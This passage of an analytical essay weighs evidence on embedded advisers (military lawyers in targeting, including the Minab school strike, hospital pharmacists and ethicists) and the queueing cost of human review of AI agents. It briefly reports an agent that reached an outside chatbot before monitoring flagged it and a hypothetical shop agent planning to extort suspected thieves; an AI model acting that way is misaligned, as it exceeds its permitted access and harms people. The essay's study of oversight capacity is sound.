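These results rest on fewer people than the headline sample suggests, since only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for the headquarters. They also answered alone, from a short written description, whereas members of a targeting cell can question analysts and argue with colleagues. Discussion might bring people's judgments closer together, but it might also pull them toward the most senior person's view, so agreement within a cell would not by itself show that its members had judged well.

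Still, the experiment is a serious problem for the first premise. Suppose the staff expect an attack on the air base to kill about 50 civilians. The officers who named a limit divide at roughly that number, so two of them chosen at random could easily give opposite advice. Whether a strike went ahead would then depend partly on who was on shift. An adviser's miss rate on such a case can't be measured either, because there is no agreed answer. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, says of the exchange rate between military value and civilian lives that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

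Adding a legal or ethical expert would not reliably make a commander more cautious. The academics' median for the headquarters was two and a half times the officers'. The academics were also more open to irrelevant influences. Their answers were affected by the order of the two cases and by a figure of 30 deaths, which the researchers mentioned in some versions of the experiment before asking for a judgment. The researchers detected neither effect in the officers.

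The results also count somewhat against the second premise, since the officers understood the rule in outline about as well as the academics. If a commander already knows that proportionality matters, a lawyer who reminds him of it adds little. There may be more to gain from having someone apply the rule calmly. Statman and colleagues argue that officers and soldiers under threat tend to become more permissive about force, and that a duty to stop and think about civilians helps to correct this. But their experiment did not test that argument, because it took place far from any threat.

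The researchers found that experts converge on extreme cases, where the expected deaths are tiny or enormous compared with the military value, so a lawyer can be a reliable check on a plainly outrageous strike. Most strikes lie in between, and a later philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on whether they can offer practical guidance in those cases.

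Amichai Cohen, a law professor who published a reply alongside the Hebrew report, thinks the experiment focuses on the wrong part of the rule. In his view, the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. The commander must gather the information a reasonable commander would, plan to reduce the harm, warn people where possible, and investigate afterwards. He points out that no court has convicted anyone of breaking the rule solely because the number of deaths was too high. In the few convictions by international criminal courts, the defendants had also failed to take precautions.

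Cohen's argument is persuasive when applied to an adviser's job. Two lawyers who would never agree on whether 50 deaths are too many can still agree that nobody has checked who lives next door. Advice about missing checks is more reliable than advice about how many deaths are acceptable, and a commander can act on it without first settling a moral question.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, who also replied, would rather make the weighing itself less vague. He suggests that the staff ask what loss among their own civilians they would consider acceptable if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage, and that they express the military advantage in lives saved wherever they can, so that they are comparing lives with lives. An adviser could put either question to a commander in a minute or two, although the answers would depend on guesses about how the war would go.

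### Errors of law and errors of fact

Participants in the experiment could take the description of the target as true, but commanders can be wrong about what a target is and how many civilians are near it. These are errors of fact, such as bombing a market in the belief that it is a barracks. An error of law is a mistake about what the rules permit, such as bombing a market because fighters sometimes shop there. If the strike would still have been unlawful had the commander been right about the facts, the error is one of law.

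The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 resulted from an error of fact. American troops were evacuating people from the city's airport and expected another attack, because a suicide bomber had killed 13 of them and many more Afghans there three days earlier. Drone operators followed a white car for hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

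US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, first announced this as a self-defence strike on an imminent threat. Its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, acknowledged on 17 September that it was a mistake. If there had been a bomb in the car, most military lawyers would probably have approved the strike, provided the expected harm to people nearby was not excessive. Knowing the law better would not have helped anyone see that there was no bomb.

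A lack of time limits the questions a lawyer can ask, but more time does not necessarily fix the problem. In Kabul the staff had several hours of video of the right man and misread it. Once people believe that they are watching a bomber, loading containers into a car looks like loading explosives, and more video of the same kind can make them more confident. An adviser who had sat with the staff all day would have been exposed to the same interpretation. This is a drawback of the close involvement that Huntley recommends, which also gives a lawyer the information needed to ask good questions.

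### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. According to Just Security, the strike killed more civilians than any other single US attack since 1991.

The reported tolls differ, partly because they count different people. PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster, reports 168 civilians killed. Just Security reports more than 168, most of them young girls, and adds that a United Nations fact-finding mission initially found Iran's figures credible. In a newsletter, Micah Erfan writes that reports range from 150 to 175 (*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). The lower figure of 123, from a Bloomberg investigation, is a minimum for the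 children alone. Some headlines have confused it with the total toll, including the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026), which says the strike killed "123" without saying that these were children.

The main cause seems to have been old information, including the coding that still marked the school as part of a military base. Just Security cites reporting that the intelligence was more than a decade old.

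Bloomberg's investigation, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, names four contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline, in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, overstates these findings by saying that the Pentagon blames AI. Kalinin (2026), reporting the same investigation for the Ukrainian outlet Focus in *A Failure of Intelligence and Technology*, identifies the AI system as Maven, which the US military uses to help find and select targets.

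Maven's role in this case is disputed. Its maker, Palantir, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. An old database entry could have misled people without any AI, so Maven's use doesn't establish that it caused the error.

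AI may have mattered more by speeding up the work. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a lawyer needed 20 minutes to ask where the information on each target came from and how old it was, 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, or about 14 lawyers working the full 24 hours. The staff could have done much of this before the war, and probably did for the opening day, but approval given that early has to be renewed before the strike.

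It is unclear whether a lawyer reviewed this target, and if so, when and what the lawyer asked. A lawyer may have approved the site years ago, when it was military, in which case the failure was that nobody reviewed it again. A lawyer may have reviewed it shortly before the strike and accepted the description on file, which would count against the idea that a lawyer's presence leads to good questions. Or the target may have received no individual legal review, in which case the strike would be evidence about what happens when advisers are absent. Just Security has called for the investigators to establish whether, and at what point in the process, anyone assessed the strike's legality.

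The investigation has been slow to produce answers. On 13 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an administrative inquiry led by a general from outside Central Command. It can recommend discipline and changes of procedure, and any sign of a crime should go to criminal investigators. According to a CNN report relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators interviewed service members who took part, and the Pentagon delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

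### Who could have caught the mistake

The target file apparently described the building as a military site with no children in it. If that had been true, a lawyer would have had little reason to object, so by the test above, Minab looks like another error of fact.

Commanders' duty to take feasible precautions includes checking what they are about to hit. In 2023 the Pentagon amended its manual on the law of war to say that taking such precautions "is a legal requirement". Just Security notes that a strike can break the law even if no one intended to kill civilians, and that recklessness or gross negligence could make it a war crime. A strike based on a mistaken belief about a building can therefore be lawful if the staff did what they reasonably could to check it, but unlawful if they relied on a ten-year-old entry when a recent photograph was available.

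This gives lawyers a way to catch factual errors using ordinary legal questions. A lawyer who can't recognise a school from the air might still catch the mistake by asking for the date of the newest image and refusing to call the precautions adequate until someone produces it. But the lawyer depends on other people for the answer. If the analyst wrongly says the information is current, legal training doesn't particularly help the lawyer notice.

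Specialists in civilian harm are better placed than military lawyers to challenge a target file. In recent years the US military has set up teams of them, including a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in the Pentagon and staff at the regional commands. They work on preventing civilian deaths as well as assessing reports of them. In its policy, the Pentagon instructs those who assess such reports to consider information from outside the military, such as the work of journalists and humanitarian groups. People who live in a town know which building is the school, and an adviser with access to that knowledge can contradict the target file, while a lawyer who sees only the same file as everyone else cannot.

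The Pentagon has "significantly slashed" these staff, according to Just Security, and officials told Bloomberg that staff cuts contributed to the Minab strike. This suggests that the specialists had been useful, but it doesn't show that they would have saved the school, since it isn't known whether the larger teams would have examined this target among the hundreds struck that day. The officials may also have their own reasons for emphasising the cuts, which were a political decision made above them.

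Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the software compares each target with recent images, maps and local records, which people find tedious and can easily skip when there are 1,000 targets. But if it mostly checks targets against the military's own database, it will repeat the staff's error of identifying a base in Minab.

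## Evidence from hospitals and laboratories

The military evidence has no control groups. Hospitals also put advisers beside people who make dangerous decisions, and some have compared the results with those for similar patients treated without an adviser. The most studied adviser is the pharmacist who joins doctors on ward rounds. There are fewer studies of clinical ethicists, but several of those studies are randomised trials.

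### Pharmacists on ward rounds

Hospital pharmacists traditionally check a drug order after the doctor has written it and moved on to the next patient. In the 1990s a teaching hospital in Boston tried having a senior pharmacist join the rounds in a medical intensive care unit. The pharmacist stayed in the unit for the rest of the morning and was on call for the rest of the day. Leape, Cullen and colleagues (1999), in *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events*, measured the effect, using a coronary care unit without such a pharmacist as the control.

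The researchers read the records of 275 patients, picked at random from the two units before and after the change, and counted injuries caused by preventable mistakes in ordering drugs. In the unit with the pharmacist, the rate fell from 10.4 to 3.5 injuries per 1,000 patient-days (one patient staying one day is one patient-day). In the control unit, it went from 10.9 to 12.4. In a 15-bed unit, the fall would mean about one fewer injury every ten days.

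Doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. That figure alone proves little, because somebody else might have caught the same mistakes. *Understanding and mitigating medication errors*, a 2025 review, concludes that staff and systems intercept most medication errors in intensive care. The fall in injuries is better evidence, since it reflects only mistakes that nobody caught.

PubMed, the US index of medical research, labels this study a randomised trial, but the researchers used random selection only to choose which patients' records to read. One unit got a pharmacist and the other didn't, and more than a year passed between the two periods. A new senior doctor in the unit with the pharmacist could also have lowered its rate.

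Later studies found similar results. In *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues (2010) tested the idea in Amsterdam because ward pharmacists were less established in Dutch intensive care than in North America. They found fewer prescribing errors and less harm. *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003) reported 78 per cent fewer preventable drug injuries on general wards in Detroit when a pharmacist joined the round. But the ward with the rounding pharmacist had two pharmacy staff and the control ward had one, so the additional staff member may explain some of the difference.

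*Critical care pharmacists in intensive care units* (Imam, Almurayeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent pooled estimate, from 16 studies with 37,925 patients. Compared with patients in units without a pharmacist, patients in units with one had 0.39 times the odds of a drug injury and 0.72 times the odds of death. The studies' results differed by far more than chance would produce, so the averages are a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

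An earlier review gives a reason to be careful with these numbers. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Pharmacist Participation in Multidisciplinary Critical Care Teams* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2019) pooled 14 studies and found that, with a pharmacist on the team, the odds of a preventable injury fell to about a quarter and the odds of a non-preventable injury fell to about half. A pharmacist can reduce non-preventable injuries a little by getting doctors to prescribe fewer drugs, but a fall that large suggests that the units with pharmacists were also better in other ways or had less sick patients.

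The same worry applies to pharmacist-led treatment with blood thinners. *The effect of pharmacist-led interventions on the appropriateness and clinical outcomes*, a review of this treatment, reports that patients under pharmacist-led care had about a third of the usual risk of going into hospital in quasi-experimental studies, which compare groups without assigning people at random. In the two randomised trials the risk was practically unchanged, at 0.98 times the usual, though with so few trials the result is compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to nearly a doubling. Still, randomised trials of pharmacists on rounds might not confirm the full effect. The reduction in prescribing errors is probably real and the reduction in injuries fairly likely, but a reduction in deaths is much less certain.

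### Whether presence adds anything

A hospital pharmacist could review orders from an office, so the case for embedding an adviser depends on what being present adds. Three studies are relevant to this question.

In a surgical intensive care unit, doctors made 1,660 prescribing errors in 11,755 monitored drug orders, or about 14 per cent, before any pharmacist was involved. The rate fell to 5.1 per cent when a pharmacist reviewed the orders, and to 3.3 per cent when the pharmacist also joined the rounds. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* attributes the second drop to the rounds. But most of the improvement came before the rounds, and the doctors were learning over time. Errors fell from 348 in the first part of the review phase to 274 in the second. The phase with rounds had 401 errors, or about 200 in each half, which is roughly what the existing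 trend would have produced without the rounds.

How advice is given seems to matter too. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* describes a hospital in Taiwan where doctors had accepted 65 per cent of pharmacists' written recommendations about antibiotics. When pharmacists joined the daily rounds and spoke to the doctors directly, acceptance rose to 89 per cent. A spoken recommendation allows the doctor to object and the pharmacist to reply. It is also harder to ignore, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that decisions improved.

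The largest difference comes from an emergency department in Hobart, Tasmania, described by Atey, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting (PPMC) on Medication Discrepancies and Errors*. They compared three ways of writing a patient's first hospital drug chart:

| How the chart was written | Patients | Share with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor wrote it without a drug history from a pharmacist | 588 | 61.4% |
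| A pharmacist compiled the history, then the doctor wrote the chart alone | 230 | 49.4% |
| A pharmacist compiled the history, agreed a plan with the doctor and wrote the chart for the doctor to endorse | 230 | 3.5% |

Giving the doctor better information was associated with a drop of 12 percentage points. Discussing the case and writing the chart together was associated with a further drop of 46 points. If these figures are even roughly right, sending a decision-maker a well-researched note is much less effective than talking with them.

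There are three reasons to think the gap is inflated. Staff chose which patients went into each group rather than assigning them at random. The study defined an error as an unintentional difference between the chart and a list that a ward pharmacist later drew up, and a chart written by one pharmacist is more likely to match a list written by another. The study also left out patients for whom ward pharmacists never drew up this list, who made up 40 per cent of the jointly charted patients but under 5 per cent of the others. *Influences on surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis decision making* reports that an earlier Australian study of joint charting had a very similar result, with errors for 3.7 per cent of patients against 78.7 per cent under ordinary charting.

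The Hobart pharmacists also did more than advise. They wrote the drug order, and the doctor had to endorse it before a nurse gave the drug. Neither could complete the chart without the other. This arrangement is closer to the Baghdad paddles than to the advisory role that American military lawyers formally have.

### Ethicists in intensive care

An ethics consultation in intensive care often starts with a dispute. A family may want to keep a patient on a ventilator when the doctors think treatment is hopeless, or the doctors may want to continue when the family thinks it is. The ethicist gathers the facts, asks what the patient would have wanted, sets out the acceptable options and tries to help the two sides agree.

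Lawrence Schneiderman of the University of California, San Diego, led the largest trial, published in 2003, which covered 551 patients in seven US hospitals. Staff identified patients whose treatment involved a conflict over values, and the hospitals offered an ethics consultation to a random selection of them. Among the patients who died in hospital, those offered a consultation had spent an average of 8.7 days there, against 11.6 for the others. Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, also gives the averages for intensive care (6.4 days against 7.9) and for ventilation (6.5 against 8.2). Of all the patients offered a consultation, 63 per cent died, against 58 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

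The researchers called treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient went on to die, and counted a reduction in it as a success. This measure is questionable because nobody knew at the time which patients would die, and some of them may have wanted those days of treatment.

Analysing only the patients who died also weakens the randomisation. A consultation might lead a family to stop treatment for someone who would otherwise have left hospital and lived for another month. That patient would then count among the deaths, probably after a short stay, and would lower the consultation group's average stay even if every other patient's treatment stayed the same. The trial can't rule this out, although the similar death rates suggest that it didn't happen often.

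Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues later tried to involve the ethicist before any conflict arose. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013), they randomised 384 patients in a San Francisco hospital who had been in intensive care for at least five days. For 174 of them, an ethicist automatically visited the patient and family, looked for open or hidden conflicts, and followed the case until discharge. Among the patients who died, the median time in intensive care was 11 days in both groups. Days on a ventilator, days of artificial feeding and costs were also about the same. Schneiderman was one of the researchers, which makes the result more credible because he had reason to hope for a different one.

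Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, ran a trial in Taiwan with 62 patients whose doctors or nurses had asked for an ethicist. Staff and family reached a consensus on the goal of care for 28 of the 33 patients assigned to consultation, but for only 7 of the 29 assigned to usual care. However, the researchers defined consensus differently for the two groups. Following any of the ethicist's suggested options counted as consensus in the consultation group, while the family and staff had to agree in the usual-care group.

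The lengths of stay in that trial are also odd, because most of the gap between the two groups seems to have opened before anyone asked for an ethicist. Patients assigned to consultation had a median hospital stay of 25 days, against 70 for the others. Counting only from the start of the conflict, the medians were 7 and 21 days. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate of the earlier gap, but the groups probably differed from the beginning.

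The table adds Schneiderman's earlier pilot trial, from 2000.

| Trial | Patients | What brought the ethicist in | Difference in intensive care stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman's pilot | 70 | A conflict noticed by nurses | 9 days shorter, among those who died |
| Schneiderman's seven-hospital trial | 551 | A conflict noticed by staff | 1.4 days shorter, among those who died |
| Chen and colleagues | 62 | A request from a doctor or nurse | 13 days shorter, all patients |
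| Andereck and colleagues | 384 | Five days in intensive care | None, among those who died |

The two small trials found the large effects, as often happens when chance and selective publication inflate early results. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a review by the Cochrane network, which assesses medical evidence, covers all four trials and rates the certainty of every finding as very low. By contrast, *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a 2022 review of reviews, rates the evidence that ethics consultation shortens intensive care by about 1.2 days as moderate to high in quality. Given the problems above, the Cochrane rating is easier to defend.

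The Cochrane review suggests that the trigger for consultation may explain why Andereck's result differs from Schneiderman's, which is arithmetically plausible. If one in five long-stay patients had a conflict, and consultation saved each of them 1.4 days, the average saving across all patients would be about 0.3 days. A trial in which 108 patients died could not detect a saving that small. Andereck's trial is therefore weak evidence against consultation in a real dispute, though it is better evidence that sending an ethicist to everyone, whether or not there is a problem, achieves too little to notice.

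Some hospitals use a narrower automatic trigger. Since 2013, a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, has required an ethics consultation whenever anyone asks to withdraw a patient's life-sustaining treatment. Tying review to one irreversible act is a sensible use of an adviser's time. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,150 of these patients. Between 2013–14 and 2018–20, the average time from consultation to withdrawal fell from 5.0 to 2.6 days for patients with neurological conditions, and from 3.6 to 2.1 days for others. But every patient in the study had a consultation, and Taiwan also changed its law on end-of-life care in 2013, so the drop can't be attributed to the consultations.

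In Schneiderman's two trials, large majorities of staff and families called ethics consultation helpful, yet 29 per cent of family members and 25 per cent of staff found it stressful. In San Francisco, 75 per cent of patients and relatives in the ethicist's group rated their care highly, compared with 84 per cent in the control group, though the difference may be due to chance. The Cochrane review raises the possibility that a service provided by the hospital tends towards satisfying hospital staff.

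### Why the pharmacist results look stronger

Pharmacists' results look better than ethicists' partly because pharmacists were tested less rigorously. The four ethics trials were randomised, while most of the evidence on pharmacists comes from comparing one ward or period with another. Ethicists' record would look better if researchers had judged them only by before-and-after studies. One such study, from Richmond, Virginia, in 1998, found better communication and shorter stays.

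The outcomes studied also fit the pharmacist's job better than the ethicist's. Researchers can count the drug errors a pharmacist is there to prevent, but Chen and colleagues note that no study has reported an instrument for measuring whether an ethicist has helped people make a morally sound decision. Researchers have instead counted days in hospital, because hospitals record them. An ethicist who persuades doctors to continue treating a patient who wants to live may have done an excellent job but would make these figures worse.

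But the tasks also differ. Two pharmacists would usually agree on whether a dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, and the doctor can look up the answer on the spot. An ethicist asked whether to continue ventilation is in much the same position as the experts who could not agree on how many civilian deaths an air base was worth. Ethicists seem to have more influence on narrower questions. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a 2022 review, includes a study in which consultations changed the management of at least half the cases about whether an adult was competent to refuse treatment, or about who should decide for a patient who wasn't. They rarely changed the use of laboratory tests or limb restraints for dying patients.

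The pharmacist and the doctor also want the same thing. No doctor wants to give the wrong dose, and accepting a correction takes a few seconds and perhaps hurts the doctor's pride a little. In Boston, the chance that the operator heeds an objection, as used in the formula from the first section, was 99 per cent. Ethicists are more likely to meet people who already disagree. Of the 62 requests in the Taiwanese trial, 37 involved a disagreement between the staff and the family.

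The pharmacist also has the advantage of advising earlier than the ethicist. On a round, the pharmacist gives advice while the doctor is still deciding what to order, so the order is easy to change. By the time an ethicist arrives, the patient may have spent a week on a ventilator and the family may have stopped trusting the doctors.

Pharmacists also get quick and frequent feedback. A blood test can show within a day or so whether a new dose is right, and a pharmacist who makes several recommendations each morning soon learns which ones doctors find useful. The falling error counts in the surgical unit suggest that the doctors learn too. An ethicist, by contrast, may see a handful of cases a year and never find out whether the advice was good. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of US hospitals in which the median number of consultations was three a year.

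Moral expertise may not be what makes ethics consultations work. Commenting on the Richmond study in *Ethics Consults*, Rubenfeld (1998) called the consultations a "talking cure" and argued that the ethicists had mainly helped people to communicate. If so, a good mediator might do as well, and the trials provide little evidence about the value of ethical advice itself.

Even pharmacists may be able to help less when there is little time. In *Clinical Outcomes of Pharmacist Involvement in Cardiac Arrest and Trauma Resuscitations*, Patel, Wee and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of pharmacists who help when a patient's heart has stopped or after a serious injury, and described their contribution to patient outcomes as unclear.

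### Ethicists and social scientists in research teams

Laboratories resemble AI development more closely than hospital wards do, but the evidence from them is much thinner. Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, spent almost three years in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado in the 2000s. He met researchers regularly to discuss decisions they were making at the time, asking about the opportunity, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the possible outcomes of each. His role did not include objecting to their choices. The idea was that explaining a choice aloud might help researchers notice something about it, much as Huntley found when he asked intelligence analysts to explain their reasoning.

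Fisher reported that these conversations led to changes in experiments and safety practices. He then led a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which sent ten doctoral students into twenty laboratories in several countries for about twelve weeks each. The students also recorded changes in how scientists talked about their work and sometimes in what the scientists did.

The records are useful because they were written while the decisions were being made. But the person recording the change usually hoped to cause it, and the scientists knew what their visitor was interested in. As with the judge advocates in Dickinson's interviews, neither the visitor nor the scientists could know what would have happened otherwise. The studies did not measure whether the changed experiments were safer or better for society.

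In 2020, Stuart McLennan, Amelia Fiske and colleagues, a group centred on the Technical University of Munich, proposed "embedded ethics" for medical AI. They wanted ethicists to work with development teams from start to finish, so that ethical problems would come up while the design could still change. Ethicists who have since worked this way describe running workshops, interviewing developers and patients, and looking for bias in the data. These accounts are reasonable evidence that developers will tolerate an ethicist and sometimes find one useful. They do not compare products built with and without an ethicist, so they can't show that patients are better off.

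A trial at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium comes closer to that kind of comparison, although it placed psychologists rather than ethicists in the teams. Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues (2024), in *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*, randomised the order in which ten departments received four months of coaching. The coaches sat in on team meetings, gave doctors feedback on how they led the meetings, and offered individual sessions on difficult treatment decisions, which about half of the doctors attended.

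The researchers looked at whether doctors put limits on treatment in writing, such as an instruction not to attempt resuscitation. Among all 6,614 patients, an estimated 3.4 per cent received such an instruction with coaching, compared with 1.9 per cent without. Deaths within a year did not differ significantly. The result is promising but not firm, because the researchers decided to analyse the whole group only after the original plan ran into trouble.

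Meanwhile, the staff's own ratings of the ethical climate rose by only 0.02 points, when the researchers had hoped for 2.8. Decisions apparently changed without the staff perceiving a change in the culture. This mismatch raises doubts about the laboratory studies, which rely heavily on what participants say about their own thinking.

The original plan relied on staff to use an anonymous alert in the electronic record to flag patients who might be receiving excessive treatment. The researchers needed 605 flagged patients but got only 125, out of more than 7,000. Asked why, with more than one answer allowed, 75 per cent of nurses and 54 per cent of doctors said their attention to the study had faded, while 44 per cent of nurses and 28 per cent of doctors mentioned a fear of blaming doctors. An adviser who waits for others to raise concerns will miss many cases because of fading attention and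 fear of blaming colleagues, even when raising a concern is anonymous and takes only a few clicks.

### Tasks that suit a present adviser

These studies suggest that an embedded adviser helps most when a mistake can be checked against an agreed standard, when the adviser sees cases without waiting for someone to flag them, and when the decision is still easy to change. It also helps if the operator would want to avoid the mistake anyway, and if both sides soon find out whether the advice was right. This inference rests on a few dozen studies at most, largely of pharmacists and largely without randomisation. Pharmacists on rounds have all of these advantages, so the studies can't isolate the effect of each one. A trial that gave pharmacists and ethicists the same access, timing and caseload would be a better test, but nobody seems to have run one.

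By this standard, an adviser watching an AI agent should be good at noticing when the agent is about to send a customer's file to the wrong company. The adviser can compare the name on the file with the address, and the operator will be grateful for the correction. The shop agent's plan to demand money from suspected thieves is a harder case, because reasonable people could disagree about it and the shop's owner may want the money.

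Software can often handle the easier kind of case. *Understanding and mitigating medication errors* lists both pharmacists and decision support built into electronic prescribing among the measures that reduce errors and harm. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a pharmacist on the round therefore has to ask what the pharmacist would catch that the prescribing software wouldn't. A company hiring an adviser for its agents would have to ask the same question about the adviser.

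## What waiting for advice costs

A pharmacist on a ward round can correct a dose in seconds because they are beside the doctor, already know about the patient and are free at that moment. Other advisers take longer. The wait, or latency, has four parts: the time it takes for someone to notice that a case needs advice, for an adviser to become free, for the adviser to understand the case, and for someone to decide.

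### Where the time goes

Measuring each part of the wait separately helps show where time could be saved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on an agent that had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Extra reviewers would have saved at most the three minutes the case spent in the queue.

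The quoted timings don't show how much of the two and a half hours went to understanding and how much to deciding. If the reviewer spent the time working out what the agent had done, clearer records would have helped. If the reviewer knew after ten minutes and then had to find someone with the authority to stop the run, giving the reviewer a veto would have helped more.

Embedding an adviser mainly shortens the time the adviser needs to understand the situation. Huntley's lawyer on the operations floor had already heard why the commander wanted the target, so a late question needed only a short answer. AI agents are much harder to follow this way because they write so much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long the company's staff would need to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein,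 2026) gives the figures by department, at a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week of output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research.

A company would need about eleven people doing nothing else to read everything that one engineer's agents wrote. An adviser to engineers therefore has to read selectively, and will often need to learn a case from the beginning when a question comes in.

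The time before anyone notices a case is the hardest part of the wait to measure, because a case that nobody notices never enters the queue and has no recorded wait. Agents could raise questions themselves, but they are poor judges of urgency. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compares them to a group of children in which the one who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as the one with a bleeding finger. An adviser who can't tell which questions are urgent has to look at all of them before knowing which should have come first.

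### How queues grow

If a lawyer needed ten minutes, half the time assumed earlier, to review each of the 1,000 targets that the US military struck in Iran in 24 hours, the reviews would take 10,000 minutes. That would keep about seven lawyers working for the full 24 hours.

Seven lawyers would still not be enough, because cases don't arrive evenly. If three targets come in together, two may wait, even if a lawyer was idle an hour earlier. The table uses a standard formula from queueing theory and assumes that targets arrive at random, review times vary randomly around ten minutes, and the next free lawyer takes the next case.

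| Lawyers on duty | Share of time each is busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | Nearly 3 hours |
| 8 | 87% | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 77% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 69% | Under 1 minute |

The three-hour figure is a long-run average, and a single day is too short for waits to grow that long. But real targets tend to come in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. An organisation that wants quick advice has to pay for advisers who are idle for a fair part of the day, and its accountants may well see that idle time as waste.

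The table's figures also apply only if any lawyer can take any case, but an embedded lawyer belongs to one team. If each of eight lawyers sat with a separate team and received an eighth of the targets, the average wait would rise from 6 minutes to 66, because one lawyer could be idle while another had a long line. Familiarity with the team might make up for this. If it cut each review from ten minutes to about six and a half, the separate lawyers would finish a typical case slightly sooner than the shared ones, including the wait. Whether familiarity saves that much time would have to be measured, and the answer probably differs between a team that strikes similar targets every night and one whose work keeps changing.

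AI makes the queue worse by speeding up everything except the review. Suppose the staff take an hour to find and study a target and the lawyer takes ten minutes to review it, a seventh of the total time. If software cuts the hour to one minute, the review still takes ten minutes but is now ten elevenths of the total. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same effect in AI research, where each step that companies automate makes the remaining human steps look slower by comparison.

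An organisation that can't hire more lawyers can let the queue grow, strike fewer targets or shorten the reviews. Four lawyers working around the clock would have less than six minutes for each of 1,000 targets in a day. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Short reviews are one way approval could fail to ensure control, because the lawyer still approves each target but no longer has time to ask how old the intelligence is.

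### Thirty thousand agents

Pistillo and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. If each agent sent an adviser one question an hour, and each question took five minutes to answer, the advisers would need to give 150,000 minutes of advice every hour, which would keep 2,500 of them constantly busy. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 would take about 10,500 advisers. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees.

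The question rate is only illustrative, and the number of advisers needed depends almost entirely on it. If each agent asked one question a week, 15 advisers on duty would cover the work, plus a few more to keep the queue short. Human advisers could therefore handle rare questions, but they could not keep up with routine ones. It is hard to decide which questions are rare and important enough to send to an adviser before anyone has looked at them.

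Anthropic's current human review is much smaller in scale. Pistillo and colleagues put it at about 50 records of agent activity a week, almost always reviewed within a week of the activity, which is too late for advice. At that pace, reviewers would need nearly two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident. They could presumably go faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster.

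Software that applies written rules causes almost no waiting. In Tallam's reference implementation, the program takes less than ten microseconds to decide whether an action is permitted, so it could make 30,000 decisions in under a third of a second. That time covers only applying a rule to facts that are already in the right form. When the facts are unclear, Tallam's design can escalate the case to a human, who needs time to understand it.

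### Whether a review pays for itself

The first section compared the benefit of advice with a single cost of review. It is useful to split that cost into the adviser's pay and the delay, because adding advisers raises the first and lowers the second. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·F + c + D

As before, p is the share of proposed actions that are bad, H the harm a bad one does and f the false alarm rate. The other terms are:

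- d, the chance that the adviser catches a bad action and the operator heeds the advice
- F, the average cost of a false alarm
- c, the adviser's cost per action
- D, the cost of delay per action

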